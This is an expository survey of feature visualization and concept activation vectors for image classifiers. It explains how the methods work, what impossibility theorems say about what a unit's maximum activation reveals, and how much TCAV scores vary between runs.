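# Feature visualization and concept-based explanations: what is known about their reliability

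## How feature visualizations and concept vectors are made

Feature visualization and concept-based explanation are two families of interpretability methods, which researchers use to study what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A feature visualization is a synthetic input, usually an image, that an optimization program adjusts until it strongly activates one chosen part of the network. Concept-based methods start from an idea that a person can name, such as stripes, and use examples of it to test whether the network represents it and whether the network's outputs depend on it. The best-known concept-based tool is the concept activation vector, or CAV, a direction in the network's activation space that is meant to represent the idea.

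Both kinds of method were developed for networks that process images, where a classifier can do well on its test images for a bad reason. If an object usually appeared against the same background in the training photographs, the network may have learned the background instead, and test photographs from the same source will not expose the mistake. A common check is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect an output. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that such maps show where in the picture the evidence lies but not what the network detected there. Feature visualizations and CAVs are meant to show what it detected.

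### Units, layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through a stack of layers, typically 10 to 30 in the networks that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described in *Inceptionism* (2015). Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. During training, a program repeatedly runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

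A unit is one neuron or one channel of a layer. A neuron produces a single number for each image, while a channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image and produces a map of numbers. These outputs are called the unit's activation, and a layer's activation is the list of all its values. If a layer has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, its activation for one image is a list of 100,352 numbers, or a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. Units in later layers tend to respond to more complicated things. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier, from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

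The other ingredient is the gradient. For any number the network computes from an image, such as one neuron's activation, the gradient with respect to the image lists how fast that number changes as each pixel value increases. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to change the network, whereas feature visualization holds the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the pixels to change the image. For CAVs, the relevant gradient is that of a class score with respect to the activations of a middle layer.

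### Activation maximization

Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. (For a channel, f is usually the sum or the average over its map.) Activation maximization is the search for

x* = arg max f(x) − λR(x),

that is, for the image with the highest activation after the deduction of a penalty. R(x) measures some undesirable property of the image, such as very large pixel values, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

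Even the simplest case needs a limit on the pixel values. Before the ReLU step, a first-layer neuron with weights w computes little more than the sum w·x for an image x. Doubling every pixel value doubles that sum, so without a limit the sum has no maximum. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, sets the limit by fixing the norm of x, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and a norm of 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), a scaled copy of the weights that gives an activation of 5. Deeper units have no such formula, so a program has to search for the best image.

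Erhan and colleagues started from an image in which every pixel had a random value between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation and moved the image a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η is the step size. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and they stopped once the activation had almost ceased to rise. The rule has hardly changed since; *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives it in the same form.

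Gradient ascent of this kind finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, and different starting points may lead to different maxima. Erhan and colleagues tested this by trying nine random starts on networks, tiny by later standards, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Most starts ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input. They left open whether they had been lucky or whether units in such networks really do have one dominant pattern.

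Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise and maximized a class's raw score, or logit, minus λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. They chose the logit, now the standard target, because a classifier converts its logits into probabilities that add up to one. Optimization can therefore raise the probability of "zebra" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without producing anything like a zebra. They also tried maximizing the probability, and the images were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found the same, but they suggest the cause may simply be that optimizing through the conversion to probabilities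 is harder.

Besides class scores, Olah and colleagues list a neuron at a single position, a whole channel, and a whole layer as possible targets. They made most of their images with the channel objective, which fits the usual question of what a given filter detects anywhere in the image.

### High-frequency noise and its remedies

The procedure described so far does not work on a large classifier. Olah and colleagues report that it produces images full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns, to which the unit responds very strongly, and that carefully tuning the step size does not help. The program can independently change each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible images, and training did nothing to ensure that the network responds sensibly to the rest. The patterns appear to be related to adversarial examples,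 which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a classifier to err.

The architecture is part of the explanation. Most image networks shrink their feature maps in later layers, either by skipping positions (strided convolution) or by merging neighbouring ones (pooling). As a result, the gradient passed back to the image is stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and each step of the ascent adds a little more of this pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the rest.

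In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues found that they could turn random noise into a recognizable banana once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This requirement is called an image prior. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties and smoothing operations because the images in earlier work had been hard to recognize.

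Mordvintsev and colleagues' work became famous as DeepDream, largely for a variant with no fixed target. The program takes a photograph, picks a layer and amplifies whatever that layer already responds to. It repeats this on the result, so a cloud that looks faintly like a bird becomes a detailed bird. The article also contains an early example of using a visualization to find a fault. When the team generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The team suggested that the network may never have been given a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and had learned the two as one thing.

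Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the move from DeepDream to the 2017 article as a shift from what activates the network in general to what individual neurons do. Olah and colleagues sorted the methods for reducing noise into three families, and most current practice still uses methods from these families.

- Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. The program can deduct the differences between neighbouring pixels from the objective (a penalty called total variation), or blur the image a little at each step. Both also weaken genuine edges.
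- Transformation robustness means that the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. A speckle that works only in exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves by a few pixels, whereas an eye or a wheel keeps most of it.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second model, trained on real data, can produce. The results look the most like photographs. It may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the second model.

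They also changed the coordinates in which the program searches. It adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) instead of the pixels, rescaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and it separates the colour channels in a similar way. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but not the objective or its maxima, and the search tends to end in smoother images. Their full recipe ran for 2,560 steps. In each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

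None of these choices is neutral. A feature visualization is a joint product of the network and of the restraints, and two analysts with different restraints will get different pictures of the same unit. This matters for later methods as well, since most of them consist of a new restraint. MACO, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents as an answer to the poor results of the older tricks on deeper networks, holds the strength of every frequency constant and lets the program change only the phase, meaning how the waves line up and hence where edges fall. *VITAL* (2025) pulls the activations that the synthetic image causes inside the network towards the distribution of activations that real images cause. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the single best image altogether. If p(x) is the probability of x among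 natural images and s(x) the activation under study, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

with the help of a diffusion model, the kind of model behind most image generators. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images. As β grows, images with high activation become more and more common among them.

### Natural exemplars

A much simpler way to find an input that strongly activates a unit is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations, called natural exemplars. Erhan and colleagues considered this method before turning to optimization, but noted that somebody must decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and that often only part of each image causes the activation. For example, a unit whose top images all show dogs on grass could be responding to the dogs or the grass.

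Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimization is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany those causes. They also acknowledge that it usually produces one extreme example, which can be too narrow. For one unit, optimization produced an image with eyes and downward curves, and a reader would have thought the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture. The exemplars broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

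Exemplars also have a statistical problem. Zhou and colleagues show that a collection of all images above some activation threshold tends to consist largely of images that barely pass it. A slight change of threshold can therefore replace much of the collection and suggest a different meaning. Many analysts now show exemplars and synthetic images side by side, but both show only the top of a unit's activation range, so they provide limited evidence about its behaviour.

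### Concept activation vectors

Units are convenient to study because they already exist in the network, but they may not match the concepts a person cares about. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) therefore look for a direction in the activation space of a whole layer, and let the user define the concept by giving examples.

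Suppose the concept is "striped". The analyst gathers a probe set made up of photographs of striped things and negative examples, which are usually random photographs. Neither the concept nor the photographs need to have been used in training, and the sets can be small. For some of their tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst picks a layer, runs both sets through the network up to that layer and records the activations. These form two clouds of points in activation space. The CAV is a vector pointing from the negative cloud towards the concept cloud, and there are two common ways to compute it.

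The first is to train a linear classifier on the activations. Training finds a vector v and a number b such that a·v + b is positive for the activations a of striped images and negative for the others, or for as many as possible. The boundary is a flat surface, and v, the CAV, is perpendicular to it and points to the concept side. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original software defaults to a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from both sets of activations, and logistic regression is also common. The separation is rarely perfect; Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give 80 to 95 per cent as the typical accuracy.

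The second way is to subtract one mean from the other:

v = (mean activation of the concept examples) − (mean activation of the negative examples).

This requires no training, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measured average speed-up of 46 times.

The two estimators can disagree even on clean data. For example, suppose both neurons in a two-neuron layer respond to the brightness of the image, and the first also responds to stripes. Two random images, one dim and one bright, have activations (1, 1) and (2, 2). Two striped images with the same brightness levels as the random ones have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2). The means are (1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly what stripes add to the activations. A support vector machine instead returns the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second neuron to cancel the brightness. Either direction is reasonable,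 depending on whether the aim is to measure what stripes add or to find the best way to tell the two sets apart.

A CAV also depends on its negative examples. For related concepts, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which might use pictures of dots and meshes as the negative examples for stripes. The CAV then captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures, rather than textured pictures from photographs in general. They also offer two informal checks on a CAV. The first is to sort images by how well their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. The second is to apply activation maximization to the CAV as if it were a unit, which produced recognizable patterns for knitted textures and two breeds of dog.

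### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

A CAV by itself says nothing about the network's decisions. For that, Kim and colleagues measure how the score of a class changes when the activations move a little way along the CAV. Let a be the activations of an image x at the chosen layer and h(a) the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The concept sensitivity of the image is the directional derivative

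S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, multiplied entry by entry with the CAV and summed. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the images of a class for which S(x) is positive.

For example, four zebra images might have gradients (0.5, −0.2), (0.1, 0.9), (−0.05, 0.3) and (0.4, 0) at the two-neuron layer. With the CAV (1, 0), the sensitivity for the first image is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0 = 0.5, and the other three are 0.1, −0.05 and 0.4. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Using the support vector machine's direction, (1, −1), with the same network, images and probe set changes these values to 0.7, −0.8, −0.35 and 0.4. Only two are positive, so the score drops to 0.5.

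A score near 1 indicates that the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually indicates that the concept pushes against the class, but Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept without any influence can also score 0. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities. The third image above, with a sensitivity of −0.05, counts as much as the first with 0.5, and the score would still be 0.75 if all four sensitivities were a thousand times smaller. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes, but they chose the count because it is easier to interpret.

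The score is uninformative for some layers. If no non-linear operation such as ReLU follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a single CAV then scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, whatever the images show, so they exclude such layers.

Another danger is that the procedure always returns a vector, even when the examples share no concept. A classifier trained to separate one batch of random photographs from another also has a normal, and so produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues guard against this with a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negative examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In their experiments, the test removed a high score for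 "dotted" in the zebra class.

Nicolson and colleagues use a variant that compares the concept with actual random vectors. They train about 30 CAVs with the same concept examples and different random sets, and build random CAVs from pairs of random sets. They then require the mean scores of the two groups to differ at p < 0.01 in Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. The random CAVs often average close to 0.5, in which case the two tests are nearly equivalent. Otherwise, only the variant has the right baseline. With either test, a significant result establishes that the concept vectors behave differently from chance, but not that they represent stripes.

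### Concepts without labels, and concepts by design

CAVs can test only concepts that someone has already chosen. Several methods instead try to discover concepts from the network's activations, to be named afterwards. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations and computes a TCAV score for each cluster. CRAFT decomposes the activations of image crops into non-negative combinations of a few directions and treats each direction as a candidate concept.

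Sparse autoencoders do something similar on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is an additional model that learns to express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhou and colleagues explain that the extra model is used because of superposition, in which a single neuron often helps encode several concepts. The dictionary can separate these concepts, but its directions have no labels, so researchers label them using the older methods of feature visualization and exemplars. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to dictionary features, with penalties on large pixel values and total variation and with random transformations at each step. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does so in Fourier space and shows the 20 most strongly activating images beside the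 maps of each feature. Any weakness of either method therefore carries over to the labels on sparse autoencoder features.

Concept bottleneck models avoid the search because their developers choose the concepts in advance and train the network to predict those concepts first, then use them to predict the class. A later variant adds the bottleneck to an already trained network without retraining it.

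### Four questions for the user of an explanation

Schnoor and colleagues use the accuracy of the linear classifier behind the CAV to judge whether a network encodes a concept at all. If the classifier can distinguish striped images from random ones using a layer's activations, the layer carries information that separates the two sets. That information may not be about stripes if the striped images also have something else in common.

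The next question is whether the network uses the concept, since networks encode much that doesn't affect a given decision. If the zebra score in the two-neuron example depended only on the second neuron, the first component of every gradient would be zero. Every sensitivity along (1, 0) would then be zero, even though the layer separates striped from plain images perfectly. Sensitivities and TCAV scores address this question, but feature visualizations don't, because they show what activates a unit and not what the rest of the network does with the activation.

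Every standard CAV uses random negative examples, and most feature visualizations use random noise, so rerunning either method could give a different result. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis may give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The first score would suggest that the concept favours the class, and the second that it has no consistent effect.

An explanation can be stable and correct and still mislead the person who uses it. The analyst chooses the label "striped" for a CAV, and a reader may take a score of 0.75 to mean that stripes make up three quarters of the evidence for "zebra", when it is a proportion of images. Synthetic images carry a more basic risk. Several experiments cited in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that people often struggle to make sense of them.

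## What a unit's maximum reveals about its behaviour

Suppose activation maximization always found the input that activates a unit most, and everyone could understand the resulting image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of unit, a person would still know little about how the unit responds to other inputs, because a function's extremes put very little constraint on its other values.

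Supporters of feature visualization have often written that it helps people understand what a unit detects. "Understand" is too vague for a theorem, so Geirhos and colleagues use a more precise criterion, which is that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict roughly how strongly it will respond to a new image.

Their setting favours feature visualization. An input x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the unit is a function f that gives each input an activation, also between 0 and 1. The user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The user then applies a decoder, which is any rule that uses these four items to predict the activation for every possible input. A decoder may be a formula, another network or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation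 over all inputs. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether a decoder can predict f(x) exactly, predict it to within a chosen error, or at least tell whether it is closer to f_max or f_min.

### The midpoint guess

A decoder can predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input without using the images. Every activation lies between the two extremes, so this prediction is never off by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2 (Proposition 1). A useful visualization has to improve on this bound.

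Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of beating it. The theorem covers five classes: all functions, functions that a neural network can compute, functions that a network learns by minimizing its expected error, piecewise affine functions (straight pieces joined together) and monotonic functions (which never switch between rising and falling). For every decoder D and every f in one of these classes, the same class contains a function f′ with the same four items as f and

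max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2,

where D(x) is the decoder's prediction and the maximum runs over all inputs. Theorem 2 is the counterpart for the easier question of which extreme is closer. Unless f is constant, some f′ with the same four items makes the decoder pick the wrong extreme for at least one input.

Two units can have identical feature visualizations and still respond very differently to other images. For example, let x be the brightness of a single-pixel image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Unit A's activation follows straight lines through the points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.95) and (1, 1), and unit B's follows straight lines through (0, 0), (0.9, 0.05) and (1, 1). Both units have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white, so their feature visualizations are identical. But A responds strongly to all except very dark pixels, while B responds strongly only to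 pixels that are nearly white. At x = 0.5, A's activation is about 0.97 and B's is about 0.03.

Since the decoder receives the same items for both units, it must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.97 is right for A but wrong by 0.94 for B. The best compromise, 0.5, is wrong by about 0.47 for each. Raising A's corner towards 1 and lowering B's towards 0 brings this unavoidable error arbitrarily close to 0.5. The paper's proof uses a pair of functions for which the error is exactly 0.5. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, and the other reaches its maximum by halfway and stays there.

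These functions are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a large enough ReLU network can compute any piecewise affine function exactly, so the argument from this pair also applies to neural networks. For trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues construct training data by spreading the inputs evenly and giving each input the label 1 with a probability equal to the activation they want there. The function with the lowest expected error on these data is the one they started from. Knowing that a unit was trained therefore rules out neither function, unless the user also knows something about the data.

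Judging a decoder by its average error instead of its error on the worst input would not help much here. A and B differ by 0.94 everywhere between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, and by 0.85 on average over the whole interval, so any decoder has an average error of at least 0.425 on one of them.

### What the user would have to know beforehand

Prior knowledge about the unit could rule out one of the functions in such a pair. Geirhos and colleagues examined ten classes of function, ordered from weaker to stronger assumptions.

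| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict f(x) exactly? | To within a chosen error? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize expected error | No | No | No |
| It varies no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No | No |
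| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input variable | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input variable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that for every function in the class, apart from special cases such as constant functions, the decoder fails on some function with the same extremes. Some predictions can still be correct, since a user who always guesses one particular function with the right extremes will be right whenever the unit computes that function. A "yes" is much stronger, because it means the prediction is correct for every function in the class and every input.

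The positive rows hold because these functions are so simple. A constant function has only one value. An affine function of one variable is a straight line, and its two extremes are two points on that line, which are enough to determine it.

Even with two variables, a function's maximum and minimum can't reliably predict its other values. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 1 − x₂. Both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but f depends only on the first pixel and g only on the second, so at (1, 1) f is 1 and g is 0. This happens because the limits on each pixel value push the maximizing image into a corner of the allowed range, where it no longer reflects the sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could restore reliable prediction for affine functions. Erhan and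 colleagues' fixed norm does this by making the maximizing image a scaled copy of the weights.

A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which excludes functions like A. Assuming convexity lowers the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, but no further. For example, f(x) = x and a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1 are both convex and have the same extremes. They differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so a decoder must be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

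Only the row on slowly varying functions has a qualified answer. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope that the function may have. Suppose the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, the function must be a straight line. If L = 1.2, the activation at 0.5 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, but for inputs below 0.41 or above 0.59 the user can tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. If L is 2 or more, the function can go from minimum to maximum in half the distance, and the full negative result applies again. The adversarial examples in the previous section are evidence that ordinary image classifiers can vary very quickly, so this exception is unlikely to cover them.

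### From the worst case to trained networks

All these results concern guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still work well. The proofs don't show that training on photographs produces units like B where an experienced analyst would expect A. Geirhos and colleagues discuss this limitation and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions from large families, so they did not have to pick a convoluted one that no training run would find. They also concede that some counterexamples may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. Estimating how likely would require a detailed theory of which functions training tends to produce, which they leave as an open problem.

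In experiments, people who saw feature visualizations could tell, more often than chance, which of two photographs activated a unit strongly, although the experimenters had picked photographs with extremely high and extremely low activations. Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between this result and their own argument, since a person's expectations may happen to suit a particular unit. For every unit on which a person does well, they argue, there is a function with the same extremes on which the same person does badly. This matters little in practice if training almost never produces the second function. But the extremes don't determine how a unit responds to other images, so people who do well must be relying on correct assumptions about what trained units are usually like. There is no known way to check in advance whether a given unit fits those assumptions.

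The theory also suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people understood them. They started activation maximization from each unit's natural exemplars and recorded how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next, since the gradient of a linear function never turns. Units with less turning in the first steps were easier for people to understand (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02, p = 0.86). They treat the result as preliminary, which seems right.

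In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) give better evidence that lower activations matter. They set the channels of ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, to zero one at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image in the ImageNet validation set. The 0.2 per cent of images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its total effect on average, and the top 10 per cent for about 31 per cent. Strongly activating images thus matter more than their number would suggest, but most of a channel's effect on the network comes from images that activate it less strongly.

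Ignoring a unit's lower activations would be harmless if they were weaker versions of the same response. This is roughly true of one unit that Oikarinen and Weng describe, which responds to birds throughout, with different types of bird at different strengths. Another unit responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an analyst who saw only its maximum would miss the dogs. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but the second is an unmanipulated unit from an ordinary network, so training sometimes produces the kind of function at issue in the theorems. Geirhos and colleagues also compared activations inside a trained network, and their results give little reason to assume that synthetic images and photographs produce high activations through the same processing.

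### Exemplars and random samples

Many analysts add natural exemplars to the synthetic image, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that the impossibility results extend to exemplars too. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even close to those points. Oikarinen and Weng's measurements also apply to exemplars. For instance, an automatic labelling method that uses the 15 most strongly activating images covers about 0.26 per cent of a channel's effect in ResNet-50.

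Images drawn at random carry a different kind of information. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a positive result for methods that choose a label for a unit from a fixed list of concepts. Such a method runs a sample of images through the network, measures how well each concept matches the unit's activations, and keeps the best match. If the images are independent random draws, then with high probability every measured match is close to its true value. When the measure is accuracy (the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present), the error is at most

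√( log(2K/δ) / 2n ),

where K is the number of concepts, n the number of images and δ the accepted probability of failure. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.023. The chosen concept is then at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list.

This guarantee doesn't contradict Geirhos and colleagues, because it is based on a sample instead of the extremes and requires a good match on average, not a correct prediction for every input. Its meaning also depends on how the match is measured. In one of their simulations, Yan and colleagues use a rare concept, present in 0.1 per cent of images, and a unit that is active on 5 per cent. The accuracy is 95 per cent, mostly because the concept is usually absent and the unit is usually inactive. Of the images that activate the unit, fewer than 2 per cent contain the concept. Measures that use only the relevant images avoid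 this problem, but they need far larger samples when the concept is rare. The guarantee also doesn't extend to images unlike those in the sample.

### The parallel theorem for feature attribution

Two of the researchers behind these theorems, Blair Bilodeau and Been Kim, had already used a similar strategy against feature attribution methods, which score how much each feature of a single input contributed to the model's output. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies to methods that are complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature,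 each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Increasing a feature with a positive score can lower the output, although users often expect it to raise the output. In a one-feature example with input 0.5 and baseline 0, one model computes f(x) = x, and another follows straight lines through (0, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. Yet increasing the input slightly from 0.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

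Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any score and any behaviour near the input, as long as the baseline reaches beyond that neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough to include suitable piecewise linear functions. They put the result in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. If its sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of detecting a falling model, and its specificity that of recognizing a rising one, then

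specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss does equally well. A score of zero is no safer to rely on, because it doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion made no difference to patients' survival.

Geirhos and colleagues' theorem applies to any decoder that relies on the extremes, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues trace the failure to particular properties of a method and show that the plain gradient avoids it when the changes in question are small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues also come closer to an average-case result. For a family of simple polynomial models with one randomly drawn coefficient, they show that with suitable baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

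They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the scores against the networks' measured behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. For attribution, the worst case was therefore a fair guide to ordinary trained networks. This weakens the objection that the theorems on feature visualization only describe the worst case, but doesn't refute it, because the methods and tasks are different.

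As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, the user changes the feature at random many times and watches the output. If the model varies no faster than a known rate, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. For ten pixels, they estimate that detecting a small effect more than 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 queries, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

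Later theorems support similar conclusions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of a single prediction informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be computing. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative when the user knows only that the model is differentiable, since it may describe the model's behaviour only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. It becomes informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are low, much as a small L helps with feature visualization. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

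In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a result that applies to every explanation method. If a task is complex and a system performs it well, any explanation from which one could compute the system's entire behaviour must be long. The theorem is no objection to using feature visualization, which is meant to describe one unit rather than the whole network. It does imply that a short catalogue of such images cannot fully specify what a capable network does.

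## How much concept scores vary between runs

An analyst who computes the same CAV twice usually gets two different vectors, because the negative examples are drawn at random. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how large this variation is for a given N, the number of random examples. The CAV becomes steadily more stable as N grows, but the TCAV score computed from it often doesn't. They held the network, the layer and the concept examples fixed. Using a different kind of negative example, or a different layer, can change the result further.

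### The CAV settles as the sample grows

Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability by adding up the variances of the CAV's components. The sum is zero only if every run returns the same vector. For the difference of means, the calculation takes one line. The mean of the concept examples is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the mean of N independent random activations, and

variability = V/N,

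where V is the sum of the variances of the layer's activations among random images. This holds exactly for any N. Ten times as many examples cut the variance to a tenth. The typical error in a component is the square root of its variance, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

Logistic regression has no such formula. For this case Wenkmann and Garreau prove a theorem about the limit in which N grows and the number of concept examples stays the same. The limit resembles common practice, since a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images, has about 50 examples, while random photographs are plentiful. For large N, the CAV is approximately normally distributed around a limiting vector, with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof needs four assumptions:

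- The random activations surround the mean concept activation, so that in every direction from this mean a fixed share of them lies at least some fixed distance away.
- As N grows, the classifier's constant term falls at the rate that offsets the growing surplus of random examples.
- The CAV converges to some fixed vector.
- Very large activations are rare enough, which is always true if the activations have an upper bound.

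Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the CAV converges and prove how fast. They have similar theorems for support vector machines. The variance of a single image's concept sensitivity also falls as 1/N, because that sensitivity is the product of a fixed gradient and the CAV.

To test the theory, they varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each from a new draw out of a pool of 1,000 images or up to 50,000 texts, measured the variability across the 50, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They covered four kinds of data:

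- photographs, mainly with ResNet-50 and the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted
- census records, with a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the concepts male and female
- film reviews, with the language models BERT and SmolLM2 and sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives
- images paired with text, with the models CLIP and LLaVA and the same visual concepts as for photographs.

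Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variability of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N everywhere, where N is the number of random examples, but the curves they fitted, of the form a/N + b, don't all follow that pattern closely. Under a pure 1/N law, b would be zero and the variability would fall 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300. At the second of ResNet-50's four stages, the fitted variability falls 21-fold for the difference of means (7.24/N + 0.0106), sevenfold for logistic regression (7.71/N + 0.0999) and by only 37 per cent for the default support vector machine (3.01/N + 0.488). The theorems concern very large N, so these nonzero values of b don't contradict them, but 300 random examples are evidently too few to give a stable CAV with the default classifier.

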